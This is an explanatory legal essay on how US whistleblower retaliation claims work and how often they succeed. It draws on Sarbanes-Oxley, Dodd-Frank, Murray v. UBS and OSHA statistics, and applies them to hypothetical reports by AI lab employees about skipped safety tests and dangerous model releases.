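# What whistleblower retaliation cases suggest about legal protection for AI lab employees

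## How a retaliation claim works and how to read its record

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, usually their employer, to somebody able to act on it. Employers sometimes punish whistleblowers, and many countries have laws against this. A worker can bring a retaliation claim, which is a legal claim that their employer punished them for the report. The United States has no general law of this kind for private companies. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research group, describes a patchwork of federal statutes for particular industries and subjects, state laws of varying breadth, and doctrines judges have developed case by case.

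These laws matter at AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a lab's staff will often learn of a problem with a model before anyone outside can. Lab employees have only begun to bring retaliation claims. Bank analysts, nuclear technicians and civil servants have brought them for decades, and agencies and researchers have counted how those claims ended. The counts are easy to misread, partly because the laws differ in what the worker must prove and many claims end before anyone rules on them.

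### What the worker has to prove

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Labor Department, investigates retaliation complaints under 25 federal statutes. OSHA's one-page *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) lists four elements that all 25 share: a protected activity, the employer's knowledge of it, an adverse action, and a link between the activity and the action.

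The protected activity is usually a protected disclosure, meaning a report that the law protects because of what it says, who made it and who received it. Under OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022), complaining to a supervisor or giving information to a government agency generally counts, and talking to journalists about an unsafe workplace can count too. A reasonable, good-faith belief that the employer was breaking the law in question is generally enough, so an accountant who misreads the books and reports fraud is still protected if the mistake was reasonable. But the belief has to concern something the statute covers.

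Knowledge means that somebody who made or influenced the decision knew of the report or suspected it. OSHA gives its investigators the example of an anonymous complaint about the only lathe in a plant, where the worker in trouble is the only lathe operator. A lab that received an anonymous report about a safety test would likewise suspect the two people who had run it. Under what lawyers call the cat's paw theory, if a supervisor recommended a firing because of the report, and an executive who didn't know of the report simply acted on the recommendation, the supervisor's knowledge and motive count as the executive's.

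An adverse action is a punishment that might dissuade a reasonable employee from reporting. This includes dismissal, demotion, a pay cut, a transfer to duller work, a threat, or telling other employers not to hire the person. Resignation can also qualify if the employer deliberately made the job unbearable.

The link between the report and the punishment is often the hard part to prove, since few managers write down a forbidden motive. *An Overview of Whistleblower Protections* (Dinoso and Jencka) notes that employers frequently answer with a legitimate reason for what they did. The dispute then depends on a large mass of documents. Investigators look at how soon the punishment followed the report, whether managers spoke of the report with hostility, whether colleagues with the same faults were treated more leniently, and whether the employer's explanation has changed over time.

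### How much of a cause the report must be

The ordinary legal test is but-for causation. A report is a but-for cause of a dismissal if the worker would have kept the job without making it, and there can be several such causes. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, required this test for retaliation claims under Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work (SCOTUSblog, *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar*, 2013). OSHA also applies it to complaints under the general workplace-safety law.

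Sixteen of the statutes that OSHA enforces, including those on securities fraud and nuclear safety, use a test that is easier for the worker. The worker has to show only that the report was a contributing factor, which OSHA reads to mean that it played any part in the decision, alone or with other factors. The employer is then liable unless it proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. OSHA explains that phrase as meaning highly probable or reasonably certain. Six environmental statutes use an intermediate test. The worker must show that the report was a substantial factor, and the employer can then avoid liability by showing that it would more likely than not have done the same without the report.

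So the contributing-factor test keeps the but-for question but shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Suppose an engineer missed two deadlines, reported a fraud, and lost her job a month later. The evidence shows that the report played some part, but it is equally likely that the company would or would not have fired her over the deadlines alone. She loses under the but-for test, which requires her to show that the company probably would not have fired her without the report. She wins under the contributing-factor test because the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway, and even odds fall far short of that standard.

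Judges still disagree about how small a part a worker's report can play in an employer's decision for a retaliation claim to succeed, and they have disagreed for years in the case of Trevor Murray. Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it was independent. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to slant it. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second report. He won before a jury in 2017, but a federal appeals court in New York threw out the verdict in 2022 because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove intentional retaliation (Claims Journal, 2022).

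The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in February 2024. According to the official summary of *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) on Justia, a whistleblower does not have to prove "retaliatory intent", which the justices took to mean something like animus. An employer with no grudge against the worker can still be liable if it treated them worse because of the report.

In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), two of three appeals judges threw the verdict out again. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The majority found this too loose because the report must actually have helped cause the dismissal. In the majority's example, a company consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before it dismisses a whistleblower, so the report affects how the dismissal happens without helping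 to cause it. Murray's lawyers, in the *Murray v UBS Securities Petition* (2025), counted eight federal appeals courts that use the broader wording, and asked the Supreme Court to choose between the two readings. It declined on November 24, 2025, as SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025) records. The narrower reading therefore governs in New York. Most of the leading labs have their headquarters in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. The Second Circuit cited a Ninth Circuit railway case among those with the broader wording.

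### From complaint to appeal

Most claims under these federal statutes start at OSHA, where a worker can file by telephone, in any language. The filing deadlines are short: 30 days under the workplace-safety law, 90 for aviation, and 180 for trucking. OSHA first checks that the complaint is on time and alleges all four elements. If it passes, an investigator gathers evidence from both sides and decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. If there is, the result is a merit finding, which requires somewhat less proof than a hearing would. The investigator need not resolve every conflict between witnesses.

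A worker can still lose after a merit finding. Under most of the statutes, OSHA then orders the employer to remedy the retaliation, but either side can object. Under OSHA's (2015) rules for securities-fraud complaints, an administrative law judge within the Labor Department then hears the case afresh, a review board can reconsider the judge's decision, and a federal appeals court can review the department's final decision. A worker whose complaint OSHA dismissed can use the same process.

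Fifteen statutes have a kick-out provision, which lets a worker take the claim to federal court if the Labor Department has not reached a final decision within a set time. That time is 180 days for securities fraud claims, 210 days for most of the others and 365 days for nuclear workers' claims. The workplace-safety law has no kick-out. Under that law, the Secretary of Labor files the lawsuit if the investigation finds merit, according to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act*. A worker whose complaint OSHA rejects can ask the agency's national office to review the decision, but has no right to a hearing before a Labor Department judge.

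A retaliation claim can take many years. When the Supreme Court declined to hear Murray's case in 2025, more than thirteen years had passed since UBS dismissed him, and courts had twice vacated the only verdict in his favour.

### What a successful worker can get

The remedies aim to put the worker in the position they would have been in without the retaliation. For a dismissal, the default remedy is reinstatement to the old job. If that is unworkable because the job no longer exists or relations have become unbearable, the worker may receive front pay, which replaces future wages for a limited time.

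Back pay covers wages, bonuses and benefits already lost, minus whatever the worker earned elsewhere in the meantime. If an engineer on $300,000 a year spends six months out of work and the next eighteen in a job at $250,000, she loses $150,000 in the first period and $75,000 in the second, so her back pay is $225,000. Workers must make an honest effort to find another job. A researcher who finds an equally paid job after a month gets only one month of back pay, however badly the company behaved.

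Compensatory damages cover other harm, including medical bills, moving costs, distress, and damage to reputation. Some statutes add punitive damages, meant to punish and deter, but the securities-fraud statute does not. All but three of OSHA's statutes also require a losing employer to pay the worker's reasonable legal fees, and the workplace-safety law is one of the exceptions. According to the law firm Miller Nash, Murray's 2017 win brought him $653,300 in back pay, $250,000 for non-economic harm, and $1,769,287.52 in legal fees and costs, nearly twice the other two amounts combined.

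### Reading a win rate

A win rate is the share of a group of claims that employees win, and the choice of group can affect the rate more than anything the courts do. Suppose 100 employees file claims. Thirty withdraw, 35 settle, and an agency or a judge dismisses 25 claims without a trial. The other ten employees go to trial, and four win.

| Claims counted | Number | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
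| All claims filed | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Claims that an agency or judge decided | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| Claims tried | 10 | 4 | 40% |

All three rates are correct, but none gives the share of the 100 workers whose employers actually punished them for reporting. Suppose 50 were punished, of whom 30 settled because the employer's lawyers expected to lose, 16 withdrew because they ran out of money or patience, and four won at trial. Claims that settle or are never filed differ from those that reach a decision, and the resulting distortion is called the selection effect.

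George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the classic account of which disputes go to trial in 1984. In their model, each side estimates the worker's chance of winning, and they go to trial only if the worker's estimate exceeds the employer's by more than the extra cost of a trial divided by the sum at stake. If $500,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides an extra $200,000 in total, the gap must exceed 40 percentage points. A worker who puts the odds at 70% and a company that puts them at 40% will settle, because the gap is only 30 points. Cases go to trial when the two sides read the same facts very differently, which happens most in close cases.

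In their 2025 review, *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee found good support for the basic point that tried cases are not representative of all disputes. The best test they cite comes from medical malpractice, where experts read the files of both settled and tried claims. Claims that involved a real medical error went to trial 10% of the time, and claims without one 23%. Employers usually know better than anyone why they fired somebody, so strong retaliation claims may also tend to settle. If they do, the trial win rate understates the strength of retaliation claims as a whole. But the malpractice result may not carry over, and a study of injury lawyers' files in New York found almost no difference between settlements and the expected value of a trial. Priest and Klein's best-known prediction, that under certain conditions plaintiffs win about half of tried cases whatever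 the law, has had only modest support, so a win rate below 50% does not prove that judges are biased.

Klerman and Lee argue that, in many plausible settings, differences in win rates between decision-makers or over time still reveal something about the law or the people applying it. A jump in one agency's win rate after Congress rewrites a statute is better evidence of this kind than the rate in any single year.

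Settlements leave the largest gap in the record. The statistics count a worker who settles in three months for two years' pay and a clean reference the same as one who has run out of savings and accepts eight weeks' pay on whatever terms come with it. OSHA reviews the terms of settlements that reach it, but its investigators can close a settled complaint without writing a report or any findings, so the file may not show whether retaliation took place. Kick-outs, in which a worker moves the complaint to federal court, also distort the count. OSHA marks the complaint closed and does not add a jury verdict three years later to its tally of merit findings.

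### Three reports from an AI lab

The retaliation records of other industries are relevant to AI labs only if a lab employee's report resembles the ones covered by those industries' whistleblower laws. Three hypothetical reports serve as a test.

Report A is that the company misled investors or the government. For example, a lab tells its investors that it ran a full set of safety tests before releasing a model, but an employee knows that managers skipped half of them. Murray reported something similar and sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under that law, a company whose shares trade on the stock market may not punish an employee for reporting a reasonable suspicion of criminal fraud or a breach of securities law.

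In Report B, an employee says the company broke a safety law. For example, managers might withhold a serious incident that a statute requires the lab to report to a state agency within a fixed time. The employee's protection depends largely on which law the company broke and which statute covers the report. A complaint about hazards to the lab's own staff would fall under the workplace-safety law, with its 30-day filing deadline and its reliance on the Secretary of Labor to sue. California's general whistleblower statute is broader. According to LawAI, it covers reports of a violation of any federal, state or local law, made to a government agency or inside the company.

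Report C is that the company is doing something dangerous that no law forbids. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though internal tests show that, with a little effort to get around its safeguards, the model gives very effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, a 2025 guide for technology workers, says that some laws protect people who report tangible safety risks, but California's general statute is not one of them. Under that statute the claim fails at the first element, so the other three don't matter, even if the company admits in the dismissal letter that it fired the employee for the report. The employee might still argue that the firing violated a clearly established public policy, but judges apply that doctrine so differently that even a lawyer can seldom predict the result.

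Other lawmakers have closed this gap for other workers. The 1989 statute that Dinoso and Jencka quote lets federal employees report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if no law was broken, and Illinois has a similar rule for employees in general. California has since added a narrower protection for people who work on the largest AI models. Where no such rule applies, a lawyer advising the employee who made report C would check whether the same facts could support a report like A or B. For example, if the lab had told investors that its tests found nothing alarming, the employee could report that false statement as well as the danger.

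## Claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 to 2026

Report A, in which a lab misleads its investors, is close to what Congress had in mind when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, just after accounting frauds had brought down the energy trader Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. Cynthia Cooper, an internal auditor at WorldCom, had uncovered the fraud there and taken it to the board. The Act forbade public companies to punish employees who reported fraud as she had, and advocates expected a great deal of it. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), law professor Richard Moberly's study of the Act's first three years, quotes the legal director of a whistleblower group who called the Act "the promised land".

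### What the Act protects

The Act protects reports of six kinds of misconduct: mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, securities fraud, a breach of any rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a breach of any other federal law against defrauding shareholders. The SEC regulates the sale of shares and other investments. Wire fraud is probably the broadest of the six, since it covers the use of emails, phone calls or online payments in schemes to get money or property by deceit.

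The Act protects a report only if it goes to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the company with authority to investigate. It does not cover reports to state agencies or journalists. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, rejected the claims of two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper.

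An employee originally had 90 days to complain to OSHA. The Dodd-Frank Act extended this to 180 days in 2010. The period starts when the employee learns of the punishment, even if it takes effect later. If a lab tells an engineer on March 1 that her job will end on June 1, she has until August 28 to file, whereas counting from her last day would give her until late November.

OSHA notifies the SEC of each complaint and has 60 days under its rules to issue written findings. If it finds for the employee, it can order the company to reinstate them immediately, even while the company contests the finding, unless the company shows that the employee is a "security risk". An AI lab might well argue this about an employee it had accused of copying internal documents.

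### Which AI labs the Act reaches

The Act applies to companies that have registered a class of securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, which are mostly companies whose shares trade on an American exchange. Since 2010 it has also applied to any subsidiary whose finances appear in the listed parent's consolidated accounts. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are all listed, so their AI researchers in the United States are protected even if a subsidiary employs them. Their researchers abroad, including the many at Google DeepMind in London, probably are not. Moberly found that Labor Department judges consistently rejected claims from people who worked in other countries.

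Two more labs, xAI and Anthropic, came under the Act during 2026. SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's xAI earlier in the year, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so the Act covers xAI as a subsidiary. Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared the company's registration statement effective on November 18 and that it expected its shares to start trading on the Nasdaq the next day.

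Anthropic had filed publicly in October, but in *Stalcup v. Sonoma College* (2006) a Labor Department judge held that the Act did not cover a company whose registration statement had not yet taken effect. On that reading, an Anthropic employee dismissed on November 10 has no claim under the Act, while a colleague dismissed on November 20 for an identical report does. An employee who reported a problem in the summer and lost her job in December could argue that she is covered too, because when the Act was new, judges accepted claims from people who had made their reports before it took effect, so long as the retaliation came afterwards.

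OpenAI remains outside the Act's coverage of public companies. It confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for an IPO in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). By December 1, the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

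An OpenAI employee might also argue that OpenAI is covered as a contractor, since it sells services to many listed companies. The Act forbids retaliation by a listed company's contractors, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that this protects the contractor's own staff. But the employees in *Lawson* worked for private firms that managed mutual funds, and they had reported suspected fraud on the investors in those funds. An engineer who reports concerns about what OpenAI tells its own investors is in a very different position, and a court could easily decline to extend the ruling that far.

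### Why the early claims failed

Moberly wanted to know why so few people won under a law that looked so favourable to them. He obtained OSHA's decision letters through a freedom-of-information request and added the opinions of the Labor Department's judges. The resulting 706 decisions included every OSHA decision on complaints filed between August 2002 and July 2005, and every judge's decision up to June 2006. He and his assistants coded more than 120 features of each decision. Studies of employment law often rely instead on the opinions that commercial databases publish, which are a small and unrepresentative part of all cases.

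Employees filed 491 complaints in that period. OSHA decided 361 of them and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6%. The judges decided 93 cases and found for the employee in six, or 6.5%. In one of those six, the employer did not appear at the hearing, and the department's review board later reversed another. In fiscal 2006, just after the study's OSHA data end, the agency resolved 159 more complaints and found for the employee in none of them.

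The most telling comparison is with airline workers who reported safety problems. Congress had copied the Sarbanes-Oxley procedure and burden of proof from the aviation statute, and OSHA investigated both kinds of complaint. From fiscal 2003 to 2005, the airline workers won 19 of the 194 complaints OSHA decided, or 9.8%. Because the written standard of proof was the same, something else must explain the gap between their win rate and that of Sarbanes-Oxley complainants, whether it was the quality of the complaints, the difficulty of the subject, or the way investigators read the newer statute.

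Moberly sorted the reasons OSHA and the judges gave when they ruled for an employer into three groups: procedure (such as a missed deadline), the scope of the Act, and proof that the report had led to the punishment. A single decision could give several reasons.

| Type | Reason for ruling against the employee | OSHA (324 decisions) | Judges (83 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Missed the 90-day deadline | 18.8% | 33.8% |
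| Scope | Employer not covered | 15.4% | 28.9% |
| Scope | Report not of a protected kind | 18.2% | 24.1% |
| Scope | No reasonable belief in a violation | 5.6% | 14.5% |
| Scope | Punishment not an adverse action | 11.1% | 9.6% |
| Proof | Report not a contributing factor | 35.5% | 21.7% |
| Proof | Employer showed it would have acted anyway | 11.7% | 14.5% |

OSHA based two-thirds of its rulings for employers at least partly on procedure or scope. The judges did so in 95% of their 83 rulings for employers, and based the other four on proof alone. They held a hearing in 26 of the 93 cases they decided. Most people who lost before a judge never got a ruling on why the company had fired them.

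Judges could enforce the filing deadline strictly. In one case, an employee agreed to delay filing while she and the company tried to settle, and the company agreed not to object later that she was late. The talks failed, she filed, and the judge dismissed her claim as late despite the agreement. An employee in talks with a lab today has 180 days to file rather than 90, but she would be unwise to rely on a similar promise and file late.

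Judges were also strict about the content of reports. Employees of Stewart Enterprises told their supervisors about faulty interest calculations, late refunds and improper accounting. They lost because they could not connect the errors to a deliberate fraud. Some judges required employees to have told their supervisor which kind of illegality was involved, which is difficult for someone without legal training. Other rulings were more generous. One judge protected a report that an airline employee was using company time and materials to make sculptures for retiring colleagues, reasoning that he must have used the mail or the telephone for his sculpture business.

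Moberly's harshest criticism concerns the cases that met the earlier requirements. In 121 complaints, OSHA had only to decide whether the report had led to the punishment, and employees won 13 (10.7%). OSHA found in 84 that the report was not a contributing factor. In the other 37, the burden of proof passed to the employer, which met it in 24. Labor Department judges, by contrast, ruled for employees in five of the nine cases they decided on causation.

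Moberly concluded that OSHA was misapplying the burden of proof, probably because of how its regulations set up the investigation and because it lacked money. That may be right, but the figures do not prove it. With only nine cases, one more or one fewer win would change the judges' rate by 11 percentage points. Those nine had also survived an earlier round of scrutiny, so they may have been stronger than the 121. The fairest test would have been to reinvestigate a sample of OSHA's dismissals, which a study of decision letters cannot do.

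Fifty-seven complaints, or 11.6%, settled at OSHA. If those count as successes, employees succeeded in 14.2% of all complaints filed rather than 2.6%. But he could not find out how much the companies had paid, because the Labor Department would not release the amounts, and some settlements may have been small sums paid to end weak claims.

Congress and the Labor Department's review board have since removed some of the obstacles he found. The 2010 amendments doubled the time employees have to file and extended coverage to subsidiaries, whose exclusion had been a frequent ground for rejecting claims. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), the board stopped requiring employees to identify a specific legal violation when they make a report. Two employees of a company that ran drug trials had said that colleagues falsified trial data, much as an AI lab employee might report falsified safety tests.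 The board revived their claims and held that a report of mail or wire fraud need not concern shareholders, though some federal judges still require a connection to them.

### The record from 2018 to 2023

The low win rate did not rise after 2011, which suggests that technical obstacles were not the main reason for it. OSHA's tables for fiscal 2018 to 2023 (October 2017 to September 2023) list 803 determinations under the Act, of which nine were merit findings. No year had more than three, and fiscal 2020 had none.

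| Outcome at OSHA | 2002–2005 (491 complaints) | Fiscal 2018–2023 (803 determinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding for the employee | 13 (2.6%) | 9 (1.1%) |
| Settlement | 57 (11.6%) | 156 (19.4%) |
| Finding for the employer, or dismissal | 348 (70.9%) | 466 (58.0%) |
| Withdrawal | 72 (14.7%) | 83 (10.3%) |
| Kick-out to federal court | included in withdrawals | 89 (11.1%) |
| Sent to arbitration | 1 (0.2%) | not listed |

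Employees won nine of the 475 complaints that OSHA either upheld or dismissed, or 1.9%, compared with Moberly's 3.6%. There were so few wins in either period that the fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement that a statute more favorable to employees might have produced.

Settlements did become more common, rising from about one complaint in nine to almost one in five. Companies and their lawyers may have come to take the Act more seriously and paid to settle the stronger claims before OSHA could rule on them, leaving the agency with weaker ones. This would hold the merit rate down even as employees did better overall. The tables cannot confirm this because they do not record what anyone received. OSHA counts both settlements and merit findings as positive outcomes for the complainant, and by that measure employees succeeded in 165 of 803 determinations, or 20.5%.

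Low merit rates are normal at OSHA. Across all the statutes it enforces, including the nuclear one, it made 203 merit findings in 19,003 determinations over the same six years, which is also 1.1%. Claims under Sarbanes-Oxley differ mainly in how often people take them to court. They made up 4% of all determinations but 27% of all kick-outs. One reason is that most of OSHA's cases fall under the workplace-safety law, which has no kick-out. Another is probably money. A kick-out means paying a lawyer for years or finding one who will work for a share of the winnings, and larger lost salaries make that easier for bankers, finance directors and AI lab researchers than for truckers.

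OSHA would therefore probably dismiss a typical complaint from an employee of a publicly listed lab. Of the outcomes better for the employee, a settlement would be the most likely, and a merit finding would be very unusual. But these figures cover everyone who filed, including people who had misunderstood the Act. A well-documented claim would have better odds than average, though nobody has measured how much better.

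### Delay and a shrinking staff

OSHA missed its own 60-day target almost from the start. The average Sarbanes-Oxley investigation took 92 days in fiscal 2003 and 127 days in fiscal 2005, according to information Moberly got from the agency. The later tables show 89 kick-outs, which are allowed only after 180 days, so at least one complaint in nine was still unresolved after six months. The true share is higher because some people waited longer than that but stayed in the agency process.

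The agency has lost investigators since then. Its whistleblower programme had 145 full-time employees in 2023 and 114 in 2025, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an article by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that represents employers. Over the same period, the number of complaints that OSHA accepted for investigation rose from 3,243 to 3,352, so new complaints per employee rose by nearly a third, from about 22 to about 29. OSHA's public data page still stops at fiscal 2023, when there were 106 new Sarbanes-Oxley cases, so the figures do not yet show the effect of the cuts on these claims.

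The Labor Department's budget proposal for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, went further by proposing to move complaints under 24 statutes, including Sarbanes-Oxley, to a new Office of Civil Rights. OSHA would keep the workplace-safety complaints, and 38 of the 114 employees would move to the new office. At the 2023 caseload, the new office would have about 25 complaints per investigator and OSHA about 30, so fraud complaints would be slightly better staffed than safety complaints.

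It is unclear whether cases would move faster. The new office would also take over the department's existing civil rights work and enforce employment rules for veterans and disabled workers, and the department had not explained how it would run investigations. Specialists who handled only a few hundred fraud and transport cases a year might get better at them, but a complainant whose case changed hands in the middle of an investigation could easily lose several months. The kick-out reduces the harm for those who can afford a lawsuit.

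### Murray v. UBS and other suits in federal court

A lawsuit can take even longer. UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, a strategist in its mortgage-securities business, in early 2012, after he had worked in that business for about a year. UBS has said that it was cutting thousands of jobs and that Murray's was one of them, according to Carrier Management (2024). Murray sued in 2012, and his case took five years to reach a jury.

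On February 10, 2025, the appeals court overturned Murray's 2017 verdict for the second time, so UBS did not have to pay his damages or legal bills (Insurance Journal, *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win*, 2025). One of the three judges, Myrna Pérez, dissented. The full appeals court refused to rehear the case in May (*Murray v. UBS Securities Appendix*, 2025).

Murray petitioned the Supreme Court a second time, without success. UBS told the justices that the dispute over the meaning of "contributing factor" was "pure semantics" and would make no difference to any employee's case. Murray's lawyers replied in the *Murray Cert Reply* (2025) that the appeals court would hardly have thrown out a jury's verdict over semantics. They had a point, at least about their own client, because he lost his award over a few words in the judge's instructions.

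On February 19, 2026, the trial judge ordered a full retrial before a new jury. On March 11, UBS told the court that it had reached an agreement in principle with Murray, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026). The judge dismissed the suit the next day, according to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* (2026). Fourteen years after UBS fired him, Murray had a settlement but no verdict, so he would not appear as a winner in a tally of court judgments.

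Other employees have won large sums from juries. In 2014 a federal jury in California awarded $6 million to Catherine Zulfer, a former accounting executive at Playboy, and the case then settled. In 2017 another California jury awarded Sanford Wadler, the former general counsel of the laboratory-equipment company Bio-Rad, $2.96 million for lost pay and $5 million in punitive damages. Wadler had told the board's audit committee that he suspected bribery in China.

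Wadler's case gives lab employees in California good reason to bring both federal and state claims if they can. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that the anti-bribery law is a statute passed by Congress, not a "rule or regulation" of the SEC. It threw out his Sarbanes-Oxley verdict because the trial judge had told jurors otherwise. Wadler kept most of the money because he had also sued under California's common-law rule against firings that violate public policy, and the court upheld that verdict. The punitive damages also came from the state claim.

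Verdicts like these don't show how often whistleblowers win, because the news doesn't cover the suits that judges dismiss or companies quietly settle. Figures for job-discrimination suits may serve as a rough guide. Moberly cites research that found plaintiffs won 39.5% of federal trials in such cases in 2001. But plaintiffs won only 13% of employment cases that reached any judgment between 1979 and 2000, a figure that includes dismissals before trial. A lab employee who took a kick-out to federal court would also risk dismissal before trial, so the lower figure is probably more relevant, though whistleblowers may win more or less often than discrimination plaintiffs.

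### Going to the SEC under the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act also created a separate retaliation claim that lets the employee sue directly in federal court without going through OSHA. In most cases, the employee has at least three years to sue, rather than 180 days. The award includes double back pay, so the engineer in the earlier example, who lost $225,000 in wages after the company fired her, would receive $450,000 in back pay.

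In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that only people who reported to the SEC can bring a Dodd-Frank retaliation claim. Paul Somers lost because he had reported suspected violations only to senior managers before his company fired him. The rule disadvantages employees who raise a concern with a manager first, as most companies ask. If they are fired before they report to the SEC, they may still have a Sarbanes-Oxley claim, provided the employer is listed, but they cannot get the double back pay available under Dodd-Frank. Wadler lost the doubling of his award for the same reason.

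Dodd-Frank matters more than Sarbanes-Oxley for OpenAI's staff because it does not require the employer to be a listed company. Securities fraud laws also apply when a private company sells securities to raise money. In December 2026 OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes. An employee who reasonably believed that the company was deceiving those investors about its safety tests, and who told the SEC before telling anyone else, could sue under Dodd-Frank if the company then fired her. If she told only her manager, neither federal statute would help her. Unlike a Sarbanes-Oxley claim, a Dodd-Frank claim can also be sent to a private arbitrator under an arbitration clause signed before the dispute.

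### How the three reports would fare

In report A, managers skip half of a model's safety tests and tell investors that they ran them all. An employee at Google, Meta, xAI or Anthropic who reported this to a supervisor or the SEC would have a good argument that the Act protects the report. The argument is strongest if the false statement appears in a document the company has filed with the SEC, and Anthropic has had a filing there since it began its public offering. The employee should say which statement is false and who relied on it. The employees at Stewart Enterprises described what was wrong with the accounts but left out the fraud, and a researcher who writes only that "the evaluations were incomplete" would make the same mistake.

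The other half of report A, misleading the government, is less certain. If the lab lied to win a federal contract, the lie was probably part of a scheme to get money, so it may be wire fraud. A false answer to a regulator's question about a model's abilities may break some other law without being any of the six kinds of misconduct on the list.

Report B, about a serious incident that the lab hid from a state agency, mostly falls outside the Act's protection. The Act's list of covered laws does not include state safety laws, and the judge in the Stewart Enterprises case refused to protect a report of a possible breach of state law for that reason. The Act also does not cover reports made to a state agency. The employee would need to show that hiding the incident also deceived investors. This is plausible if the incident was serious enough to affect the share price and the company had told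 shareholders that it had no such incidents, but much harder to argue if the company had said nothing.

Judges have already rejected claims based on reports like report C. In 2004 a Labor Department judge dismissed the claim of a defence contractor's employee who had reported that the company was releasing sludge water into the groundwater, because the report had nothing to do with fraud or securities. Ten years later the Second Circuit ruled against Christian Nielsen, a fire-safety engineer at the engineering firm AECOM who had complained that the company let an employee approve fire-safety designs without proper review. People could have died as a result, but the court held that Nielsen could not reasonably have believed that the company was defrauding its shareholders.

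Suppose a researcher reports that her lab is about to release a model that can help someone build a biological weapon. If the lab has told investors nothing false about it, she is in Nielsen's position. She might argue that a catastrophe would ruin the company and that shareholders ought to know of the risk, but Nielsen made a similar argument about the harm to AECOM, and the court found it too remote. Reporting to the SEC would not help her, because the Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report breaches of securities law, and the lab has committed none.

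## Claims by nuclear workers and federal employees who reported dangers

Nielsen, the fire-safety engineer at AECOM, lost because the danger he reported had nothing to do with defrauding shareholders. The laws protecting nuclear workers and federal employees cover warnings about hazards as well as reports of crimes, so these workers' claims come closest to report C, in which a lab does something dangerous that no law forbids. If covering more kinds of reports were enough to make retaliation claims succeed, these workers should win much more often than people who report fraud.

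### Nuclear workers' complaints to OSHA

The Energy Reorganization Act covers people who work for nuclear power plants and other companies licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for those companies' contractors, or for the contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites. It protects employees who tell their employer about a suspected breach of the nuclear safety laws, refuse to take part in one after pointing it out, or testify about one. A worker who faces retaliation has 180 days to complain to OSHA.

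The worker has to be reporting a breach, so on paper this looks more like report B than report C. But the NRC's rules are so broad that in practice it covers most hazards. For example, the rules require plant operators to find and promptly correct defects in equipment that matters for safety. A technician who reports a faulty valve is therefore usually reporting a possible breach, even if she doesn't know which rule applies.

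From fiscal 2018 to 2023, OSHA made 159 determinations on retaliation complaints by nuclear workers. It found for the worker in two and dismissed 91. Workers settled another 43, withdrew 17, and took six to federal court.

| Law | Determinations | Merit findings | Settlements | Merit findings and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | 159 | 2 (1.3%) | 43 (27.0%) | 28.3% |
| Environment (six statutes) | 278 | 11 (4.0%) | 59 (21.2%) | 25.2% |
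| Aviation safety | 484 | 13 (2.7%) | 81 (16.7%) | 19.4% |
| Workplace safety | 12,957 | 105 (0.8%) | 3,443 (26.6%) | 27.4% |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 9 (1.1%) | 156 (19.4%) | 20.5% |

Nuclear workers won merit findings about as rarely as Sarbanes-Oxley complainants, who reported fraud. Nuclear workers settled more often, partly because Sarbanes-Oxley complainants are about three times as likely to leave for federal court before OSHA finishes. Excluding the complaints that left for court, 29% of nuclear complaints and 23% of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints ended in a settlement or a merit finding. Only 153 nuclear complaints remain in that count, so the difference could be due to chance.

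Differences in the legal test do not explain these rates well either. The environmental statutes have the highest merit rate in the table, although they require workers to prove more than the nuclear statute does. Workplace-safety complainants face the strictest test and cannot sue on their own, yet they settle about as often as nuclear workers.

The merit rate was also low in fiscal 2008. Of the 31 determinations OSHA made on nuclear complaints that year, 24 were dismissals, five were settlements and none was a merit finding. New cases fell from 31 in fiscal 2018 to 13 in fiscal 2023, perhaps because nuclear employers are treating whistleblowers better or because workers have stopped expecting anything from a complaint.

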